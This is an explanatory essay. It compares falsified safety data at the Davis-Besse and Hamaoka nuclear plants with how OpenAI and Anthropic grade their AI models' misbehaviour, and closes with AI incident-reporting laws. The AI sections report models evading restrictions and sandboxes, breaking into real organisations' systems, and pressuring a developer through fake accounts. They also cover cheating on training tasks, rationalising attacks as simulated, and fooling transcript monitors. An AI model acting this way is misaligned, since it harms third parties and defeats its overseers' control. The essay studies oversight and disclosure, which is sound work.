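If FirstEnergy had told the truth in its letters, the NRC would probably have insisted on its original date of 31 December. The company gained about seven weeks with the false letters. The acid had already been eating into the lid for at least four years, while the leak readings stayed within the limit.

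## Hamaoka: choosing favourable earthquake data

At Hamaoka, on Japan's Pacific coast, Chubu Electric gave its regulator genuine earthquake calculations, whereas FirstEnergy had given the NRC false counts of what its staff had seen. But Chubu's staff had picked the calculations from hundreds or thousands because they suited the company, and told the regulator they had used a neutral rule to choose them.

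### Why a stronger design earthquake costs money

A plant's design earthquake motion, or standard ground motion, is the strongest shaking its designers must allow for, according to NEI Magazine's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*. Engineers give its peak in gal, a unit of acceleration in which gravity is about 980.

If the design motion goes up, engineers have to recheck the pipes, pumps and walls that matter for safety and strengthen any that would fail. A lower figure can cut the cost of earthquake-proofing and shorten construction, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). Chubu badly wanted to save time because Hamaoka, its only nuclear plant, had been shut since May 2011. The company had closed it at the government's request because it lies near the expected centre of a huge earthquake in the Nankai Trough. Chubu applied to restart unit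 4 in 2014 and unit 3 in 2015. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which had replaced NISA after the Fukushima disaster, broadly accepted a design motion of 1,200 gal in September 2023.

### The stated method and the real one

Part of the work was simulating large earthquakes by computer. The program adds up many small earthquakes along a fault and uses random numbers to set details such as where the waves start in each patch of the fault. Each run therefore gives a different wave.

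In January 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it dealt with this by generating 20 waves, averaging them, and taking the wave nearest the average as the "representative wave". It said it measured nearness across three directions of shaking and the range of speeds at which structures sway.

Chubu Electric's *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), an interim report to the government, describes how by about 2012 the company's staff were generating many sets of 20 waves, perhaps 100 sets, each with its own representative wave. They then chose the set they wanted and submitted it as if it were the only one.

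In 2018 this stopped working. The NRA told Chubu to assess an earthquake on A-17, a fault beside the plant, and to assume that earthquakes near the site could begin at a shallower depth. Chubu moved the upper limit from 8 km to 5 km. When none of the sets contained a suitable wave, staff put all the waves (2,000 in the report's example) into an Excel file, filtered out any that rose above an existing design curve, and picked one of the rest. They then swapped other waves in and out of its set until the chosen wave was the nearest to the average.

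For the harshest scenarios, in which a plate-boundary earthquake also sets off a nearby fault, staff expected trouble and went straight to picking the wave. They accepted waves up to, for example, 1.1 times the design curve. Before adopting one, they checked it with the people responsible for designing the plant's equipment and buildings to withstand earthquakes. Staff were thus fitting the earthquake to the design, which is the reverse of how the process is supposed to work.

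The rigging may not have changed the headline figure of 1,200 gal for units 1 to 4. Chubu Electric's slides, *浜岡原子力発電所の基準地震動について* (2024), show that this figure came from formulas based on past earthquakes rather than from the simulations. The 23 simulated waves for those units peaked at 1,173 gal. In *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, Kamisawa (2026) suspects that staff wanted to stop the simulations from going far above 1,200 gal. Kamisawa calls this a guess, but the filter in the Excel file supports it.

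### How far selection can lower the result

Suppose staff use sets of five waves instead of 20 and describe each wave only by its peak. They run four sets, then assemble a fifth from waves they already have.

| Set | Peaks of the five waves (gal) | Average | Wave nearest the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 820, 930, 1,010, 1,090, 1,200 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Second run | 760, 880, 940, 1,030, 1,140 | 950 | 940 |
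| Third run | 850, 970, 1,040, 1,130, 1,260 | 1,050 | 1,040 |
| Fourth run | 790, 900, 980, 1,060, 1,170 | 980 | 980 |
| Assembled afterwards | 760, 790, 820, 850, 880 | 820 | 820 |

Staff can lower the reported figure without altering any number. Under the stated rule, they would run one set and report 1,010. If they run four sets and submit only the second, they can report 940, which is 7% lower. They can report 820, which is 19% lower than 1,010, by grouping the weakest wave from the first set with weak waves from the others, so that it is exactly average for its new set.

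A bigger pool allows a bigger reduction. Suppose the peaks of 2,000 waves follow a bell curve, with an average of 1,000 gal and about two-thirds of them between 850 and 1,150. Roughly two-thirds of honest sets of 20 would average between 965 and 1,035, and the lowest of 100 such sets would average about 915. Some 75 of the 2,000 waves would peak between 650 and 750, so staff could easily build a set around a wave of 700, 30% below the honest answer.

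Real waves are harder to match than single numbers, because each wave is a curve in three directions. But Chubu's pools could be much larger. According to NEI Magazine, the NRA found that the company had asked a contractor to choose from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases nearly 30,000. It is uncertain how much this lowered the results at Hamaoka. In March 2026 Chubu said it did not yet know what a proper calculation would have given.

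### Real numbers, false description

Selecting favourable evidence means choosing among genuine results based on what they show, then presenting the choice as if it had been made for another reason.

Choosing favourable waves differs from falsifying an entry because each record is true. Anyone who reruns the 820 wave with the same random numbers will get 820 again. It also differs from omission, because Chubu's stated method needed only 20 waves, so no particular discarded wave belonged in the file. The NRA did not know how many waves staff had run or why they had kept the ones they did.

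Chubu's staff selected favourable data, and the company also gave the NRA an untrue account of its method. Anyone who wrote that account knowing it was untrue falsified it. But someone can select favourable results unintentionally and without lying. An engineer may rerun a simulation whenever the answer looks too high, stop when it looks right, and sincerely believe that the earlier runs were flawed. An AI developer's staff could do the same with a safety test.

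### From the tip to the announcement

In February 2025 a whistleblower told the NRA that Chubu might have used data other than what it had presented, an NRA official said in ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*. The NRA contacted Chubu in May. After the first meeting, the company's president was told that this was a technical matter that staff could explain.

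Three more meetings followed. At the last, on 30 October, the NRA asked to see the originals of the contractor's reports. Less than four weeks later, the nuclear civil engineering department told Chubu's compliance office that the reports showed many sets of waves and that it had no reasonable explanation. Chubu told the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026.

As in the TEPCO case, papers from a contractor forced the admission. They were less complete than GE's because the contractor's reports left out results for the waves that staff had rejected. Staff said in interviews that they had picked the wave first in 80 cases, but the records confirmed this in only three.

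Chubu's staff also tampered with the evidence while the NRA was asking about it. The NRA's secretariat said that after the hearings began in May 2025, the company gathered and rewrote data, affecting 69 of the 225 sets under investigation. Shinsuke Yamanaka, the NRA's chairman, said he suspected a cover-up. This tampering is much closer to ordinary falsification than the original choice of waves was.

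### What the outside committee found

A committee of outside lawyers set up by Chubu's board reported in September 2026. It found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The other 17 had too few records to judge, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, so the committee cleared none of them. Its count was nearly double the 108 cases that Chubu had confirmed from records in March, which suggests that being appointed by the company did not make the committee lenient.

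The committee dated the start of the data selection to about 2012 at the latest. An unnamed source told Kyodo that staff began selecting data after an earthquake in August 2009 shook unit 5 beyond some of its design limits (reposted by nuclear-news as *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator*, 2026). Unit 5 restarted in February 2011 and ran until the shutdown that May, so if the source is right, it operated for about three months on doubtful data. Units 3 and 4 never restarted under the figures that Chubu gave the NRA.

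ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that top management had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review, which may have pushed staff into wrongdoing. The committee did not link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, directly to the manipulation.

From August 2018, staff in the company's civil engineering department repeatedly pointed out that the documents for the NRA did not describe the real method. Whistleblowers raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, and senior management dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

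Chubu had a safeguard designed for something like this. In May 2018 the NRA complained that evidence was missing from the company's submissions, and the next month Chubu appointed experienced specialists from outside the earthquake team to check them. But no rule required the manager who approved a submission to check whether anyone had acted on the specialists' comments. Chubu also had no written plan for choosing a wave. A few people reviewed each choice without recording the reasons, and staff instructed the contractor in meetings and by email.

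According to Wakasugi's *浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで* (2026), a software engineer's blog post, the committee also described a private "theory of justification" and a peculiar sense of what was right among some of those involved. These staff probably believed the plant was already safe enough, much as TEPCO's engineers believed their plants were safe enough despite the cracks.

### Resignations, pay and a plan

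Yamanaka had raised the possibility of rejecting the two reactors' applications, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). Chubu withdrew them in September, so the NRA could no longer reject them. The withdrawal ended a review that had lasted more than 12 years for unit 4, although the company intends to apply again. Hayashi and Katsuno resigned at the end of that month.

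On 6 November the industry minister ordered Chubu to improve its business, in response to Hamaoka and two other scandals over decommissioning costs and electricity prices. Its main demands concern responsibility, compliance, internal checks, procedures and management, and do not include a fine. 日本時事新聞's *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出 浜岡の地震動不正で元役員7人に報酬返納を要請* (2026) describes the 36 measures that Chubu submitted on 26 November. For future design motions, outside experts will check whether they can reproduce the calculations and whether staff chose the waves properly. Outside lawyers now advise on every internal report of suspected lawbreaking, and employees can take complaints about executives directly to the board's audit committee.

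Chubu made two employees resign and suspended four. It asked seven former executives, including Katsuno, to return half of their monthly pay for two to 24 months, but could not require them to because they had already left. It took no action against Hayashi because it had not confirmed that he was directly involved, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

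### What would have caught it

An inspector who checked Chubu's files one at a time could have recalculated each wave, averaged the 20 and confirmed that the representative wave was the closest to the average, without finding any discrepancy. The narrow spread of the assembled set in the example might make a careful reader suspicious, but it would not prove manipulation.

Chubu's own search for similar cases had the same weakness. By March 2026 its staff had reviewed about 44,000 pages of submissions for unit 4 and 78,000 pages of supporting documents. Outside the earthquake calculations, which they had not finished checking, they found no mismatches and no written instructions to use a dubious method. But Chubu acknowledged that reviewing documents alone might not uncover every kind of misconduct. TEPCO's page-by-page review after 2002 had missed falsifications for that reason.

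Keeping every run would help more. If the log held 2,000 waves for a method that needs 20, a reviewer would ask why so many were generated. The computer or the contractor has to keep the log automatically, though, because staff who choose the waves can also choose which runs to save.

Chubu could also have given the NRA its list of random numbers before running anything, and then used exactly those numbers. Staff could still have tried many lists in private and registered the one they liked, but the NRA could have prevented this by supplying the numbers itself.

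The NRA could also run its own simulations. In the 2,000-wave example, a fresh set of 20 would average close to 1,000 gal, so a company claiming 700 would have to explain a large gap. A claim of 915 would be harder to challenge from a single rerun, because an honestly chosen set might come out somewhat low by chance. The NRA would then need to rerun several cases and see whether Chubu's figures were always low. It wouldn't need to repeat all 225, because a single case picked at random would have had at least a 92% chance of being improper.

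The NRA did no such cross-check during the review. Akahata reported that Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, said on 24 November 2026 that, according to the committee's report, Chubu's staff had feared a cross-check most, and some of the misconduct would never have happened if the NRA had done one. Yamanaka replied that the NRA was considering whether to make operators keep important data traceable, but that it would not run cross-checks. Traceable data would make a later investigation much easier, but it would deter staff less than a cross-check unless they expected somebody to examine the data.

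### Japan's reforms after 2002

Chubu had disclosed unreported cracks of its own in 2002 and had worked under the reformed rules since 2003. But those rules covered parts in service and had little bearing on the choice of an earthquake wave. Chubu did not apply its design controls to the design motion because it treated the motion as an assumption that comes before design.

Hamaoka is poor evidence on whether operators have gone back to hiding cracks, or on whether the fitness-for-service rule made them more honest, because nobody at Chubu had hidden a known defect. It is better evidence on how regulators discover deception. An informant alerted the regulator in both the TEPCO case in 2000 and the Hamaoka case in 2025. The deception then took almost 26 months to become public in the first case and about 11 in the second.

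An engineer could also select favourable runs when estimating how fast a crack will grow. But the operator has to inspect the part again, and a crack that has grown faster than predicted will show that the estimate was too low. A design earthquake may go untested for decades, until an actual earthquake strikes the plant.

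## How AI developers grade their own models' misbehaviour

When an AI model misbehaves during a task, its developer usually has a transcript, which is a log of the steps the model took and often of the reasoning it wrote. A transcript contains no measurement comparable to a wall thickness, so the grader has to judge how much harm the act did and what it suggests about how the model will behave elsewhere. These two judgments can support different grades. But if the developer keeps the transcript, someone else can grade the same act again months later.

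OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both published grades of this kind in 2026.

### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents, AI models that write and run programs with little supervision. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes how another model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole record of a session, including the agent's reasoning. This monitoring covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the more severe cases go to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. OpenAI's own model therefore finds most of the cases and does the first sorting, and OpenAI's staff check the ones it ranks highest.

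Across tens of millions of sessions, OpenAI reported no cases at the top severity level and about 1,000 at the moderate level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most about one session in 20,000 contained a moderate case. The moderate cases included working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not seen an agent sabotage its work, pursue a hidden aim or deliberately underperform.

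Prompt human review is a small burden for OpenAI, so the company has no obvious reason to keep individual grades low. It has more reason to care about the published totals, since reporting zero cases at the top level is good publicity.

In one case, an agent received the same automated question about the time hundreds of times and began to answer by telling its reader to delete files and ignore earlier instructions. OpenAI and an outside reader did not dispute what the agent had written, but they interpreted it differently. OpenAI thought it looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to take control of whatever was reading the answers. The outside reader thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop, and an OpenAI researcher replied that the commands would probably not have stopped the questions.

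Outsiders could argue about that case because OpenAI had published the details, but they could not sample the sessions that the monitor graded low or never flagged, where any under-grading would be. OpenAI compared the monitor's flags with reports from its employees and found that the monitor had flagged everything the employees reported and more. This is some evidence that the monitor works, although employees probably notice only the more obvious acts.

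### "All judged to be low-severity"

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model kept working around restrictions. It once posted results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only to the company's messaging system. OpenAI paused access, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions.

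Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned acts than before, and the ones they missed "were all judged to be low-severity". OpenAI restored limited access.

OpenAI did not name the people who made this judgement or the scale they used, and it gave no count of the missed acts. It did describe three of them:

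- The model started a second coding session in a less restricted mode that the task did not require.
- It explored other machines assigned to its user and tried, without success, to get into machines belonging to other employees, for no good reason.
- It issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out.

A low grade for all three is easy to defend on the basis of harm. The attempt to enter colleagues' machines is harder to dismiss as evidence about the model, because it resembles the behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause access. An outsider could reasonably have graded it "moderate". The low grade also mattered more than the totals in March, because OpenAI was using it to explain why it had let staff use the model again.

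The newsletter writer Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing access and publishing so much detail, but he did not accept monitoring as a lasting solution for a model that keeps trying to get around its instructions.

On 21 July, the day after that post, OpenAI disclosed a much worse case. Several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later called this a "warning shot". In this case, at least, an outside organisation assessed the models' behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models, published a brief investigation in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

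### How Anthropic regraded its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and that by the next day staff had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In these tests, a Claude model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

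Over the next six weeks Anthropic changed its explanation twice.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 3 | Closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' alignment |
| 31 August | 3 | A security failure, plus two alignment problems |
| 9 September | 4 | Misaligned behaviour, which a faulty set-up had exposed |

The July search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

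In July, Anthropic argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the models may have interpreted the evidence to suit themselves, and that they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

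The evidence for the change came mostly from reruns. Staff restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, from various points in its transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. It kept taking offensive actions until the signs were unambiguous. Staff also showed the same computer outputs, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

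In July, Anthropic had found it reassuring that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. But when staff reran that transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original result may have been luck.

It is less clear whether the July grade was too low for the evidence Anthropic had at the time, because staff had not yet done the reruns. But the July post did mention that Mythos 5 had written that publishing its malicious software would be a real attack if the internet was real, and had then talked itself out of the idea. It also mentioned that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company in all four of its runs and that this had not made it stop. An engineer with nothing at stake could have read this and left the cause open. Anthropic attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly, and it did publish only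 six days after finding the incidents, but haste is a weaker excuse for a confident conclusion than for an unfinished analysis.

According to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, Anthropic also gave the milder explanation in a letter to Congress that the company later walked back, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

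### Colours for conduct

In September Anthropic called the incidents "serious" and more severe than anything in its earlier reports on its models, but not a new kind of misalignment. It also gave three aspects of each model's conduct colour grades from green to red, which it described as subjective. Mythos 5 got two reds and an orange, the internal model got a yellow, a green and an orange, and Opus 4.7 got a green and two yellows. Anthropic had not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth.

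In July, however, Anthropic had said the Opus 4.7 break-in had the most serious impact, because the model had reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Both rankings are defensible. Opus 4.7 did more harm, but it was much less likely to continue in reruns with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas Mythos 5 mostly ignored such evidence. But without written criteria, an outsider can't tell why ignoring a real company's interests is rated yellow rather than orange.

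Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can regrade that case. It withheld the other transcripts in July to protect the affected organisations. METR can see more than the public can, because its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and gives it wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November dealt with other questions, so the September colour grades are Anthropic's own.

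Automated graders can also rate misbehaviour too low. Anthropic tested whether its routine monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When staff removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Claude also did the reviewing in the search of 481 million transcripts, which is a reason for caution about that search. But the search did pick out the Mythos 5 incident again, so it was probably less easily misled.

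Anthropic's staff also made two lenient judgements before the summer. While training Mythos 5, they compared a version trained to accept failure on impossible tasks with one that was not. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now thinks that removing the training was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned.

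The other judgement was about the training tasks themselves, some of which automated monitors flagged as flawed, for example because a model could cheat on them. Anthropic disclosed in August that human reviewers had dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. By then the company was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. Commercial appeal may have influenced the choice of model, while the dismissed flags seem more likely to have resulted from overwork, but both judgements erred towards leniency.

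### An incident that an outsider found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found another incident in its own tests of Mythos 5 and reported it on 4 August. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

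Anthropic did not control whether this incident became public, and AISI published its own analysis in October alongside the company's. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they are better at recognising a test.

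The disagreement affects how to grade the newer models. When Anthropic simulated the most serious of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for Claude Opus 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure overstates the danger if these models can tell a simulation from the real internet, but it may not if they assume a simulation whenever that is convenient, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

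### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also grades its models as a whole by estimating the risk that misaligned behaviour contributes to a catastrophe. This scale differs from the one for the severity of a single act, so the company could call four incidents "serious" in September while grading the risk of catastrophe as "low".

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from Anthropic's models as very low but not fully negligible. Two colleagues reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it externally. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public version left out.

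The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, described the model sending unauthorised emails and aggressively acquiring login tokens. Anthropic again graded the risk "very low but not negligible", as NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the later version, METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but could have done more analysis in places.

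Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and corrected it three days later. Among other changes, it clarified that staff had tried to defeat one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Anthropic listed the changes at the front of the document, so readers can see how it narrowed the claim.

In August Anthropic raised the grade from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, attributes this to increased uncertainty after the recent incidents. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so it chose the more severe of two grades it considered defensible. The choice seems to have had little consequence for the company, since it published the system card on 1 September, less than three weeks after the new grade.

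The two grades may not measure quite the same thing. The relevant chapter is called "Sabotage" in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) and "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The August grade rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have come to light. Each claim is a judgement, and an outsider who doubted one could reach a different grade from the same facts. The August report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer.

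According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, Anthropic also retroactively worsened a second grade, its assessment of the risk that its models would help with known chemical and biological weapons. It did so after discovering an eleven-month gap in the filters that are supposed to block such requests. The earlier grade had been too favourable, apparently because nobody at the company knew about the gap.

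### What METR could check

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August grade for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Mowshowitz writes that the reviewers questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

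A reviewer who reads only the developer's report can test its reasoning but can't discover an incident that the developer left out. METR's later work drew on more than the developer's report. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

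Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and it used that right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

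In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with Anthropic on one grade. METR thought the company's July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, though it accepted that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Google and Meta have also given METR access. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a developer escape its control. METR published the study as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Except where the report notes otherwise, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

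### What the safety frameworks tie to a grade

The threshold that METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed depends on what a model can do, as do most obligations in the main safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold called CB-1 for a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version as before.

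These thresholds are defined in words, so whoever applies them has as much discretion as an operator deciding whether a plant is "seriously degraded". Anthropic also writes the thresholds itself, whereas nuclear operators could only lobby the NRC to loosen its reporting rules. Anthropic lists changes to two of the thresholds since February, those on automating AI research and on new weapons.

The third version of the policy, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Calvin objected to this, and also complained that a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's defence is that Anthropic needed the flexibility.

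The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies mainly on capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels".

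Misaligned acts have had a smaller formal role. Bowman and colleagues described their 2025 pilot report for Anthropic as practice for obligations that might apply later, because the policy had so far applied mainly to deliberate misuse by people. Misaligned acts can still raise a risk grade, as they did in August 2026. But when OpenAI and Anthropic explained their pauses that summer, neither cited a severity grade that had required one. OpenAI chose to suspend its long-running model, and Anthropic chose to stop outside cyber tests of unreleased models and to halt some of its riskier training for several weeks.

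A severe grade may therefore trigger nothing automatically, apart from any legal duty to report the act. This gives researchers less reason to understate the severity than TEPCO's managers had, since the managers expected a reported crack to prolong a shutdown. It also means that a severe grade does not guarantee a response. In September Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what to report and when. Those criteria would be a reportability threshold, although the company would again be writing its own.

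### Severe grades and unflattering disclosures

OpenAI rated two of its own models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for cyber risk, the worst grade on its scale. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported test results that it said supported the rating. Both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI could check the grade as an outsider because it could run the models itself.

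A "Critical" rating obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, so giving one is evidence that the company will accept a grade that imposes obligations on it. It is weaker evidence that the company would grade misaligned acts as strictly. A developer that calls its model dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's capability, whereas a model that ignores instructions doesn't attract customers.

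The disclosures of misaligned acts are better evidence on that point. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not know until Anthropic told them, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists less dramatic admissions from the August report, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. OpenAI described its long-running model's misbehaviour in detail when few people outside the company could have known about it.

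Anthropic may have had other reasons to publish, since it was calling for coordinated limits on the pace of AI development and cited the incidents in support. A disclosure also can't show how many acts staff graded as minor and did not disclose. A company could be candid about its few worst incidents and still grade thousands of less serious ones too low.

The company also accepted setbacks that no grade had required. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated them only after repairs, according to Anthropic.

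A day after the September regrading, Anthropic corrected two details. Mythos 5's malicious package had been publicly available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the internal research model had entered only one neighbouring system, not several. Both errors had made the incidents look worse than they were, which staff trying to play them down would be unlikely to do.

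## What AI law requires developers to report

OpenAI published an account of its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but California's AI safety law did not require the company to report it to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at a state hearing on 10 August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

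The European Union has its own rules on reporting AI incidents, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident counts.

### Two definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

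- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

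A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. An earlier version counted only incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

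The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition leaves out near misses.

Article 73 of the Act sets reporting deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines in days for those reports. The table uses the Code's July 2025 version, the Act's original timetable and, for New York, the State Senate's *S. 8828*.

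| | California | EU, most capable general-purpose models | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
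| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
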